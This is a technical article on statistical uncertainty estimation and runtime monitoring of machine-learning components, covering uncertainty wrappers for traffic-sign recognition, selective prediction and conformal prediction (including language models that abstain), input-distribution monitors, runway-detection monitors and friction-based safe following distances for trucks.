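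The recogniser's output can also be a factor. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) did this for a network that classifies cells, and one version used a separate tree for each kind of output. The same would help with stop signs, because outputs of "no stop sign" and "stop sign" have different chances of being wrong.

Next, an algorithm grows a *decision tree* from outputs that the developers have already marked as right or wrong. It tries every factor and every threshold, such as "more than 2 mm of rain per hour", and picks the split that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is the Gini index, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p of the outputs is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the index is 0.18. Suppose rain divides them into 800 dry images with 20 errors and 200 rainy images with 80 errors. The weighted average of the two groups'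 indices is

0.8 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 0.48 ≈ 0.135,

so the split is useful. The algorithm then splits each group again in the same way. The final groups are the *leaves* of the tree.

The data for growing the tree need not be representative. Kläs notes that poor-quality images, which affect the error rate most, may be rare in a representative sample, and the algorithm needs enough of them to find good thresholds. Gerber and colleagues therefore varied the weather evenly in their training data and used realistic weather only afterwards.

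Realistic frequencies matter in the next step, *calibration*. The developers send a separate, representative set of labelled images through the finished tree and count the images and errors in each leaf. If a leaf contains too few images, they *prune* it, which means that they remove the split above it and merge the groups. The medical wrapper required at least 200 data points per leaf for one cell type and 50 for the others. For each remaining leaf, the developers compute an upper bound on the error probability at a chosen confidence level. This is how the result might look for three leaves at 99.9% confidence, with invented counts:

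| Leaf | Outputs | Errors | Observed error rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sharp image | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Rain, sharp image | 3,000 | 12 | 0.40% | 0.90% |
| Fog at dusk | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |

The foggy leaf has the highest bound although it contains no errors, because 200 images say little about rare errors.

The counts apply only inside the application scope, so the wrapper also needs a scope check, such as the satellite check for border crossings. Fraunhofer IESE's *Using statistical distance measures for evaluating scope compliance at runtime* describes another approach, which measures statistically how much the data during operation differ from the data used in development. If the check gives a probability s that the input is outside the scope, and the leaf's bound is u, the cautious assumption is that every output outside the scope is wrong. The total uncertainty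 is then

s + (1 − s)u.

With s = 1% and u = 0.12%, this is about 1.1%, and almost all of it comes from the scope check. The value of s is also harder to justify than that of u, because a representative sample of the scope contains no out-of-scope examples.

During operation, the wrapper measures the quality factors, follows the tree's branches to a leaf, and reports the bound stored there and the result of the scope check. A tree with eight levels needs at most eight comparisons, and an engineer can see from the tree why a particular image received its bound. The car's response, such as rejecting an output when its bound exceeds some threshold, is a separate decision.

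Developers have to measure the factors during calibration with the same instruments the car will use. A poor rain sensor will put some rainy images in the dry leaf. If it also does this during calibration, the model's errors on those images count towards the dry leaf's bound, and the bound remains valid. If the developers calibrate with exact weather records and the car uses the poor sensor, the dry leaf's bound will be too low. In Gerber and colleagues' study, the weather values came from a driving simulator, so the results don't include such measurement errors.

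The *UncertAInty* project at Fraunhofer IESE, the institute where Kläs and Sembach worked, now contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a planned international specification on describing and measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

### Ten images of the same sign

A car approaching a traffic sign can combine several outputs before deciding, as Pai's braking system does. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested a wrapper for such combined outputs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They started from 1,307 series of German traffic sign photographs, each with about 30 images taken during one approach. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for the final test.

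The photographs came without weather information, so the researchers added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they drew realistic combinations from 2.7 million settings based on German weather records and street locations. They made 28 copies of each series, each with a different setting, and took ten consecutive images from each copy. The 392 calibration series supplied almost 110,000 images.

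The recogniser misclassified 7.89% of the individual test images. Taking a majority vote, which chooses the class the recogniser has output most often so far during the approach, reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten steps, and to 3.69% at the tenth image. The vote makes no difference for the first two images, because the latest image decides a tie.

The combined output needs its own uncertainty estimate. The extended wrapper adds four factors to the tree: the share of outputs so far that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different classes output so far, and the total certainty of the outputs that agree with the vote. The first and last were enough for the best result. As before, the researchers grew a tree with up to eight levels, pruned it until every leaf had at least 200 calibration samples, and computed bounds at 99.9% confidence.

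The lowest uncertainty that the extended wrapper could guarantee was 0.72%, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. This was less than half the lowest uncertainty that a wrapper using single images could guarantee, and it applied to almost twice as many cases. The recogniser's overall error rate was 5.57%, but it did much better than that on a large group of images.

Groß and colleagues also tried simpler ways to combine the uncertainties of the single images. They compared them using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and what happened, counting 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. One part of this score, overconfidence, comes from estimates that were lower than the observed error rate. Lower is better for both:

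| Uncertainty of the combined output | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all uncertainties so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties was by far the most overconfident method. If each of three images has an uncertainty of 5%, the product is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. This is the probability that all three outputs are wrong if the errors are independent. But dirt on the sign appears in all three images. If it makes the recogniser fail on all of them or none, the probability is 5%, 400 times as high.

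The product would be too low for a majority vote even if the errors were independent, because two images with the same wrong class are enough to outvote the third. The probability of at least two errors is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Taking the lowest uncertainty so far avoids assuming independence but favours estimates that are too low by chance. Taking the highest is cautious, but one bad image early in the approach keeps the uncertainty high until the end. The extended wrapper needs no formula for combining uncertainties because it counts how often the vote itself was wrong.

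Dependence between images also affects the wrapper's own bounds, because the calibration images came from only 392 series. If the best leaf also held 65.9% of the calibration images, it contained about 72,000 of them, and a bound of 0.72% corresponds to about 450 errors. With an intraclass correlation of just 0.1 between images from the same series, those 72,000 images would provide as much information as about 3,700 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 1.1%. If the recogniser got each series either entirely right or entirely wrong, the bound could be no lower than 1.7%, even with no errors in any of the 392 series.

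The wrapper showed no overconfidence on the 392 unseen test series, so the 0.72% figure may be about right for these signs and this simulated weather, but the stated confidence of 99.9% is harder to accept.

### How much data a leaf needs

A leaf's figure is a test-set bound for a small part of the scope, and only the calibration images in that leaf count towards it. This is how many independent images a leaf needs at 99.9% confidence if it contains no errors:

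| Bound | Images in the leaf | Images in total, if the leaf covers 1% of the scope |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 0.72% | 956 | 95,600 |
| 0.2% | 3,451 | 345,100 |
| 0.001% | about 690,000 | about 69 million |

A leaf with the minimum size of 200 therefore cannot get a bound below 3.4%, however good the recogniser is. The medical wrapper's smaller leaves, with 50 data points and 99% confidence, cannot get a bound below 8.8%. Most leaves cannot get a bound as low as one in 100,000, and the targets for aircraft are lower still.

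Splitting the data can raise the error bounds. Suppose a recogniser makes no errors on 20,000 calibration images. At 99.9% confidence, the bound for the whole scope is 0.035%. If a tree divides the images equally among 20 leaves, each leaf has 1,000 images and a bound of 0.69%, about 20 times as high. The monitor would then report a higher uncertainty for every output, although there is no evidence that any leaf is worse than another. Splitting helps when errors are common enough to appear in the calibration data and are concentrated in a few leaves, as in the traffic sign study.

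The last column assumes ordinary driving. As with separate bounds for situations, the developers can save effort by sending cars out in fog. They still need the right proportions inside the leaf, so 3,451 images from a single foggy morning would not be enough.

A minimum leaf size has the same weakness. In the traffic sign study, one series supplied 280 calibration images, so a leaf with 200 images could in principle show only one physical sign. A minimum number of separate signs or drives per leaf would be a better safeguard.

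The number of leaves also matters, because the developers have to divide the permitted 0.1% among them for all the bounds to hold at once. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves, and a bound of 0.72% then requires 1,724 images without an error in each leaf, instead of 956.

Where data are scarce, some researchers rely on expert judgement instead. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for the pedestrian detector in a self-parking car. The monitor uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of conditions and the probabilities with which they influence one another. The network combines weather, lighting and speed with the results of dropout and an assessment of the training and test data. During operation, the monitor uses the current conditions to compute how much to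 trust the detector.

Unlike a wrapper with a minimum leaf size, such a monitor can estimate the error probability under a condition that rarely occurs in the data. But experts supply most of the initial probabilities, which the developers may later refine with data from simulation or use. Until then, the estimate reflects the experts' opinion, and no count of observed errors bounds how far it can be from the true probability.

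### Different images in the same leaf

The sample limits favour large leaves, but a large leaf can mix easy images with hard ones. The wrapper's best leaf in the traffic sign study covered about two thirds of all cases. Suppose a tenth of the images in such a leaf come from a condition that no quality factor measures, such as a faded sign. If the recogniser misclassifies 5% of these and 0.2% of the others, the leaf's error rate is

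0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.68%.

A bound of 0.72% is correct for the leaf as a whole, but the error rate on the faded signs is almost seven times as high. If their share of the leaf doubles, the leaf's error rate rises to 1.16%, but the monitor still reports 0.72%.

This is the same grouping loss as for images with equal confidence scores. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes how this loss limits the choice of tree size. Smaller leaves contain less variation, but each has less data for estimating its error rate. In the paper's example, a tree with a single leaf had a grouping loss of 0.15 and no calibration error. A finer tree reduced the grouping loss only to 0.12 and added a calibration error of 0.29, so its estimates were worse overall. A wrapper's bounds protect against errors from scarce data, because a leaf with little data gets a high bound, but they don't protect against variation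 within a leaf, which can't be detected from the error count.

A better quality factor helps more than a finer tree. If the car could measure how faded a sign is, the algorithm could give faded signs their own leaf. Developers can look for missing factors by checking what the errors in a leaf have in common. If they then change the tree, they need fresh calibration data, just as they need a fresh test set after retraining on missed images.

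Another problem is that the estimated uncertainty can change abruptly at the border between two leaves. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector whose tree splits at a distance of 15 metres. Pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres can receive very different uncertainties, although the detector performs almost equally well at both distances. The averages for the two leaves remain correct, but if the measured distance fluctuates around 15 metres, the reported uncertainty jumps back and forth, and the car's behaviour may too.

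Gerber and colleagues tested five alternatives to the single tree on simulated street scenes, with about 400,000 calibration images and a confidence level of 99.99%. A *random forest* averages the estimates of many trees. *Fuzzy* and *soft* trees send an image down several branches at once with different weights, so an image near a border gets a mixture of the estimates on both sides. All five alternatives made the transitions smoother. The random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122), and the others were worse (0.136 to 0.163). Overconfidence was below 0.000001 for the single tree and between 0.059 and 0.108 for the alternatives.

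These overconfidence figures probably exaggerate the difference. The calculation groups outputs that have the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. A smooth method gives almost every output its own estimate, so many groups contain only one output and have an error rate of either 0% or 100%. Each wrong output then counts as overconfidence, even if the estimates are right on average. The soft trees' results fit this explanation, because the same calculation gives them near-perfect scores for separating right from wrong outputs, although their Brier scores are the worst of all.

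The smoothed estimates still lack the single tree's guarantee, because each one mixes bounds from several leaves, and no one has counted the errors in a group of images that corresponds to that mixture. The developers could sort the estimates into bins and compute a new bound for each bin from fresh data, but the reported uncertainty would then jump at the bin borders.

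## Can a monitor guarantee the error rate of the outputs it lets through?

When a monitor attaches an uncertainty to each output, the car can act on the outputs with low uncertainty and use its fallback for the rest, which researchers call *selective prediction*. Its developers need to know how often the outputs it acts on are wrong. They can bound this error rate without trusting the uncertainties by counting errors only among the calibration outputs that the monitor accepts.

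### Counting errors among accepted outputs

Suppose a traffic sign recogniser makes 60 errors on 10,000 calibration images. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its error probability is 0.74% at 95% confidence. A monitor is then added that accepts an output only if a score, such as the network's confidence or a wrapper's estimate, passes a fixed threshold. It accepts 8,000 of the outputs, of which 8 are wrong. The bound for accepted outputs is 0.18%, about a quarter of the original bound.

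The calculation is valid because a fixed threshold divides the application scope into an accepted part and a rejected part. The accepted calibration images are a representative sample of the accepted part, so the binomial formula applies to them as it does to a whole test set. The bound would still be valid if the monitor accepted 8,000 outputs at random, but about 48 of them would be wrong and the bound would be 0.76%. A good score lowers the bound by moving errors into the rejected part. In the example, the 2,000 rejected outputs include 52 of the 60 errors, along with 1,948 correct outputs that the car could have used.

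The developers can divide the 8 accepted errors by the 8,000 accepted outputs or by all 10,000 images. The bound on *errors per accepted output* is 0.18%, and the bound on *accepted errors per demand* is 0.14%, where a demand is any image for which the car needs an answer. Errors per accepted output is the relevant rate when a car has just accepted an output, but the total number of accidents depends more on accepted errors per demand. Kläs and colleagues' 0.2% target for unmarked misses limits accepted errors per demand.

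A monitor can lower the rate of accepted errors per demand even if it can't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. If it rejects 90% of outputs at random, the rate falls from 0.6% to 0.06%, although each accepted output is as likely to be wrong as before. Reports of this rate should therefore include how often the monitor rejects outputs. Rejections can also create danger when they trigger a fallback, such as slowing down suddenly on a motorway.

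Both bounds depend on the same conditions as a test-set bound. Like that bound, they limit only the average error rate, so the rate in fog, for example, can be much higher. The impossibility results for single inputs also apply here, so no threshold can rule out a much higher error rate on some kinds of input.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers rarely know the right threshold beforehand, so they would like to try many and keep the one that accepts the most outputs while the bound stays below their limit, say 0.2%. But if they use the same data to choose the threshold and compute the bound, a threshold that is too lenient can pass by luck, just as one of ten inadequate recognisers can.

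One solution is to choose the threshold on half of the calibration set and compute the bound on the other half. If the second half has 4 errors among 4,000 accepted outputs, the bound is 0.23%, no matter how many thresholds the developers tried on the first half. They can instead use the full set for both steps and divide the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the bound for 8 errors among 8,000 accepted outputs rises from 0.18% to 0.28%. Both corrected bounds exceed the 0.2% limit that the monitor had seemed to meet.

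Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The developers list them in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and test each at the full 95% confidence. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. They can end up with a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of this is at most 5%. For a limit of 0.2%, the strictest threshold must accept at least 1,497 images, even with no errors among them, or it will fail and testing will stop immediately.

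### Language models that decline to answer

Selective prediction suits language models because they can leave a question unanswered. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, applied it to multiple-choice questions, trivia questions and questions about images. For trivia, they measured a model's uncertainty by sampling ten answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

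−Σ p_i · ln p_i, summed over all groups.

The uncertainty score is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and rises as they diverge. COIN counts the wrong answers below each candidate threshold, computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence, and uses the highest threshold whose bound meets the error target.

Wang and colleagues argue that they need no correction for trying many thresholds, because the error rate normally rises as the threshold becomes more lenient. Their formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass. This amounts to testing in a fixed order and is valid if the test starts at a threshold chosen in advance. But they describe the implementation only as picking the largest threshold that passes. That rule needs a correction even if the error rate always rises, because any of the many slightly too lenient thresholds could pass by chance.

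Across 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, the average error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target. With a target of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers that Qwen2.5-14B, a small open language model, gave to multiple-choice common-sense questions, while an earlier method, conformal alignment, kept 49%. At a target of 19%, COIN kept every correct answer, probably because the model's overall error rate was already about 19%. On trivia questions, with a different uncertainty score and a target of 11%, COIN kept 56% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's correct answers.

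An average below the target is weak evidence for a guarantee that should hold with 95% confidence, as one result shows. For another model, with a target of 25%, COIN kept 92% of the correct answers when it used Hoeffding's inequality and only 79% with Clopper-Pearson. The Clopper-Pearson bound is never the higher of the two, so it accepts at least as many answers. Its figure is lower because Wang and colleagues counted a division as zero if its test error exceeded the target, which must have happened with Clopper-Pearson in roughly 13 or more of the 100 divisions. This doesn't refute the guarantee, which concerns the true error rate, because the test half is a sample. Even with a threshold fixed in advance whose bound just met the target, the error in about 12% of test halves would exceed the target by chance.

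*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether another model has answered a factual question correctly. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it receives three web search results and judges again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it gives no verdict. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the judge Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on 5% of answers without web searches and 74% with them, at an error target of 20%.

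The calibration set contained 1,000 questions, so there were up to a million pairs of thresholds to choose from. In their main experiments, Badshah and colleagues chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts, without a correction. They also report what happens if they divide the permitted 5% error by the number of pairs. These are the shares of verdicts that the judge accepted on HotpotQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions:

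| Error target | TriviaQA, uncorrected | TriviaQA, corrected | HotpotQA, uncorrected | HotpotQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 72% |

The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. Badshah and colleagues expect that a valid method could reach acceptance rates much closer to the uncorrected figures. Without the correction, the average error rate stayed at or below the target, but only the corrected version has a proof. Choosing the pair on half of the calibration set and testing it on the other half would also be valid, and would probably reduce the acceptance rate less than the correction does, since the uncorrected method still accepted 70% of verdicts on HotpotQA at the 20% target with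 only 500 calibration questions. The developers would have to choose a pair with some margin, so that it also passes on the second half.

The table also shows that these systems are far from the limits in the stop-sign example. The judge could accept almost nothing at a 5% error target, which is 25 times as high as 0.2%. A better uncertainty score can help. When Badshah and colleagues trained an addition to the judge that predicts whether its verdict is correct, the uncorrected share of accepted verdicts on HotpotQA at the 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

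The bound also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Badshah and colleagues had another language model label answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. When they required an exact match instead, the share of one judge's verdicts that were accepted on a third set of questions fell from 56% to zero at the 15% target. A labeller that is too generous would instead make the bound too low.

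Web pages also change, so search results during use may differ from those during calibration. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches about three months later. The new and old results overlapped by only 47% for TriviaQA and 40% for HotpotQA, but the observed error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below every target. This doesn't guarantee that it will stay below them after further changes.

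### Sets of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of possible answers, like the methods in the impossibility theorems. The probability that the set contains the right answer is its *coverage*. In the common version, *split conformal prediction*, the developers first compute a score for each of n calibration inputs that shows how far the model was from the right answer. For a grip estimate, this can be the absolute error. For a classifier, it can be one minus the softmax score of the right class. They sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

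k = (n + 1) · (target coverage), rounded up.

For a new input, the set contains every possible answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, k is 91. If the 91st smallest error of the grip estimates is 0.08, the set contains all values within 0.08 of the current estimate. When the error on a new input is ranked with the 100 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so it is among the first 91 with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs.

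However, the 90.1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a car maker will usually have only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that the coverage of a single predictor follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. With 100 calibration inputs, the coverage of about 46% of predictors falls below the 90% target, and that of about 10% falls below 86%. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the coverage falls from about 3 percentage points to about 1.

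Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore choose k so that the coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. With 100 calibration inputs, 90% coverage at 95% confidence requires k = 96 instead of 91, which makes the sets larger. The calculation is the same as for a Clopper-Pearson bound. With k = 96, four calibration scores lie above the threshold, and the bound for 4 errors in 100 is 8.9%. With k = 95, five scores would lie above it, and the bound would be 10.2%, just over the permitted 10%. Choosing the threshold this way needs no correction, because a higher threshold can only enlarge the sets and reduce the errors. This differs from selective prediction, where a more lenient threshold can raise or lower the error rate.

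The method can also provide the kind of limit that the stop-sign example requires. Suppose the developers calibrate on images of stop signs, and the car rules out a stop sign only if the set contains "no stop sign" and nothing else. Coverage of 99.8% then means the car wrongly rules out at most 0.2% of stop signs. The average guarantee requires only 499 calibration images, but with that many, the predictor's actual coverage has a 37% chance of being below 99.8%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 1,497 images, the same number that a test without a miss requires.

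Coverage doesn't limit the error rate among sets that contain only one answer. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer and that 500 of the 1,000 contain both "stop sign" and "no stop sign". Those 500 must include the right answer, so all 50 errors are among the 500 single-answer sets, which have an error rate of 10%. Coverage therefore limits accepted errors per demand but not per accepted output. To bound the error rate of accepted outputs, the developers have to use selective prediction again and count the errors among single-answer sets.

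An uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely a single answer is to be wrong, so it serves a different purpose from conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compares the two methods, a combination of them, and an uncertainty estimate built into the model. The wrapper was the most reliable for the uncertainty of a single answer, which conformal prediction isn't designed to estimate. The combination did best for sets of answers. Its sets adapted better to the difficulty of the input, and their coverage varied less between different kinds of input. Jöckel and colleagues belong to the institute that developed the wrapper, so a comparison by another group would be useful, but their results fit what each method is designed to do.

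### Inputs unlike the test data

None of these guarantees applies to a car that has left its application scope. Other monitors try to detect this by comparing current inputs with earlier data. They work without correct labels, which are often unavailable during operation, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies. Without labels, engineers treat changes in the inputs as a substitute for a measured error rate.

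*SafeML* (2020) describes such a monitor. It stores the distribution of each input feature in the training data, collects a batch of inputs during operation and measures how much the two distributions differ. One measure, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*, is

max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all values x,

where F(x) is the share of training inputs with a feature value of at most x and G(x) is the same share in the current batch. If the distance is small, the system continues to trust the model. If it is large, the system switches to another method or asks a person to take over.

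The distance is not a reliable estimate of accuracy. In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier had to learn a pattern that no straight line can separate. In the worst of ten test rounds, only 51% of its outputs were correct, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance led to an estimated accuracy of 77%, and another distance measure to an estimate of 99%. The estimates were high because the inputs resembled the training data, even though the model was bad at the task.

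*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) addresses another weakness of SafeML, which gives only a yes-or-no answer based on a threshold. The paper turns the distance into a continuous uncertainty estimate that a wrapper could use. It does this by fitting a curve to the distances and error rates measured on calibration batches with an increasing share of unsuitable images.

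The monitor still needs a whole batch of samples. Farhad and colleagues calculated that a trustworthy result on simulated driving data requires 140. A car that evaluates ten images per second would take 14 seconds to collect them, and a single unfamiliar sign would hardly change the batch. Because consecutive images are similar, a batch from one foggy street can also look very different from the training data as a whole, even if the training data contain plenty of fog.

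The more basic problem is the source of the unsuitable images, which Farhad and colleagues made by corrupting photographs of German traffic signs. Where corruption makes no sense, they suggest leaving some classes out of training and using those as unfamiliar inputs. Both methods produce examples of possible problems, but neither measures how often each problem occurs. The fitted curve therefore depends on which corruptions the developers chose and in what proportions they mixed them.

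A bound on the detection rate would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope. No such sample exists, because the outside includes French road signs, a cracked lens, a circus parade and things that nobody has thought of, with no agreed frequencies. If a monitor detects every one of 10,000 images with artificial snow, the developers can bound its miss rate for that kind of snow, but not for French signs. Any monitor that accepts some out-of-scope images also has a detection rate of zero on a population made up only of those images.

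The developers can, however, measure the rate of false alarms, because a representative sample of the scope does exist. If they set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 1% of in-scope images, they can check that rate on calibration data and compute a bound. They can also prove more about rules that don't involve the image, such as the satellite check for border crossings.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

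*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on one task, in which a neural network looks for the runway in images from an aircraft that is about to land. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. In 20.2% of the test images, the network made an error, meaning that it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported a runway where there was none.

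The scope monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. Another monitor measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, amount of detail (entropy) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data. The last monitor records the ranges of values inside the network for correct detections during training, and during operation it rejects detections whose values fall outside those ranges.

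Dario and colleagues report accepted errors and wrongly rejected images as shares of all images. The errors per accepted image follow from these figures:

| Monitor | Accepted errors, share of all images | Correct outputs rejected, share of all images | Errors per accepted image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Scope | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
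| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. But the errors per accepted image fall only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Most of the overall reduction comes from rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered accepted errors to 12.0% of all images, which is not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%.

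This comparison is a little unfair to the scope monitor. It is meant to reject images the developers have made no claim about, and the network may get some of those right. These count as wrongly rejected in the table, although a safety argument would require rejecting them. Of the three monitors, the one that examines the network rejects the fewest correct outputs while catching about the same number of errors.

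Dario and colleagues then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. The results of the image-property monitor varied enormously:

| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Share of errors rejected | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 19% |
| Defocus blur, light | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
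| Fog, strong | 29% | 96% | 95% |
| Noise, light | 32% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the monitor rejects about the same share of the images the network gets wrong as of all images. It detects the corruption but doesn't identify which corrupted images the network will get wrong. Its result for light noise is perfect because it rejects nearly every image, although the network would have been right on 68% of them. The network makes more errors with medium frosted blur than with light noise, but the monitor misses most of them because the four image properties change very little.

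Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. If they are, rejecting all noisy images removes a dangerous group and loses few usable images. The monitor inside the network can't replace the image-property monitor, since it caught only 12% of the errors under light noise. On ordinary images, however, the image-property monitor rejected 19% of all images and 20% of the errors, so it was hardly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

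## What does a runtime estimate gain over a fixed one in a safety constraint?

A system can reject an uncertain output or, if the output is a numerical estimate such as how well a road grips, assume a somewhat worse value and keep operating. Groß and colleagues compared both approaches in a simulated platoon, where vehicles follow one another closely under automatic control, at the speeds of trucks on German motorways. They calculated how much closer one truck can follow another if the uncertainty of each grip estimate is known.

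In *Handling Uncertainties of Data-Driven Models in Compliance with Safety Constraints* (2021), Kläs, Adler and colleagues argued for a learned friction estimate and worked out one way to handle its uncertainty. Groß and colleagues built on this work by adding the alternatives and comparing them. The wider motivation is that strict worst-case assumptions would, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, make autonomous systems impossible to develop at a reasonable price.

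### The gap between two trucks

If the leading truck brakes as hard as it can, the truck behind must be able to stop without hitting it. The safe distance is therefore the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

d_safe = v_F · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_F + a · ρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower is still accelerating at rate a while it reacts. It then brakes at b_F, the weakest full braking it can guarantee.

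The leader's brakes and the road both limit its strongest possible braking, b_L. The road allows a deceleration of at most μ · g, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². A learned model estimates μ. Groß and colleagues assume that the follower either measures every other quantity exactly or uses a worst-case value for it.

Suppose both trucks drive at 70 km/h. The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.1-second reaction time, then brakes at 6.4 m/s², so it needs 32.1 metres to stop. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the leader needs 24.1 metres, so the safe distance is 8.0 metres. If the model instead estimates a coefficient of 0.64, as if the road were wet, the formula gives the leader a stopping distance of 30.1 metres and the calculated safe distance drops to 2.0 metres. If the leader braked fully at that gap, the follower would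 hit it.

Only an estimate that is too low is dangerous, so the uncertainty of a friction value here means the probability that the true friction is higher than that value. A follower without an estimate has to assume the highest possible friction, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1. In the example, this requires a gap of 14.6 metres.

### Four ways to use the estimate

All four methods keep the uncertainty at or below the *acceptable uncertainty*, the largest error probability that the safety argument allows for a value the system acts on.

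An *uncertainty supervisor* receives a single friction value and its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case. Because the model's best guess is too low about half the time, the developers first add a fixed margin to it. A wider margin causes fewer rejections but a longer gap whenever the supervisor accepts the value. Groß and colleagues searched for the margin with the shortest average gap.

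A *safety margin selector* receives the uncertainty of every possible friction value and picks the lowest value whose uncertainty is acceptable. The margin can then be narrow on a dry road, where estimates are precise, and wide on snow. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the acceptable uncertainty is one in a million, the margin is about 4.75σ.

Either method can also use a threshold that depends on the situation, which makes it *adaptive*. The system could accept more uncertainty at low speed, for example, because a collision would do less harm. With invented estimates and a fixed supervisor margin of 0.15, the follower would assume these friction values:

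| Road | Estimate | σ | Supervisor | Margin selector, threshold 10⁻⁶ | Margin selector, threshold 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Snow | 0.41 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On snow, the supervisor has a margin of only three standard deviations, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.13%. The supervisor therefore rejects the estimate and assumes 1.10, as if the road were perfectly dry. The margin selector still benefits from the estimate. Raising the threshold tenfold only shrinks the margin from 4.75σ to 4.26σ.

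Adaptive thresholds can each look defensible while together they allow more errors than the overall limit, so someone has to check the total. ISO 26262 addresses this risk by banning engineers from listing situations in so much detail that the safety requirements drop. Suppose the limit is an average of one error in a million. A situation that makes up a tenth of all driving would use up the whole limit at an error rate of one in 100,000. If engineers divide all driving into ten such situations and allow each one that rate, the average becomes one in 100,000, ten times the limit.

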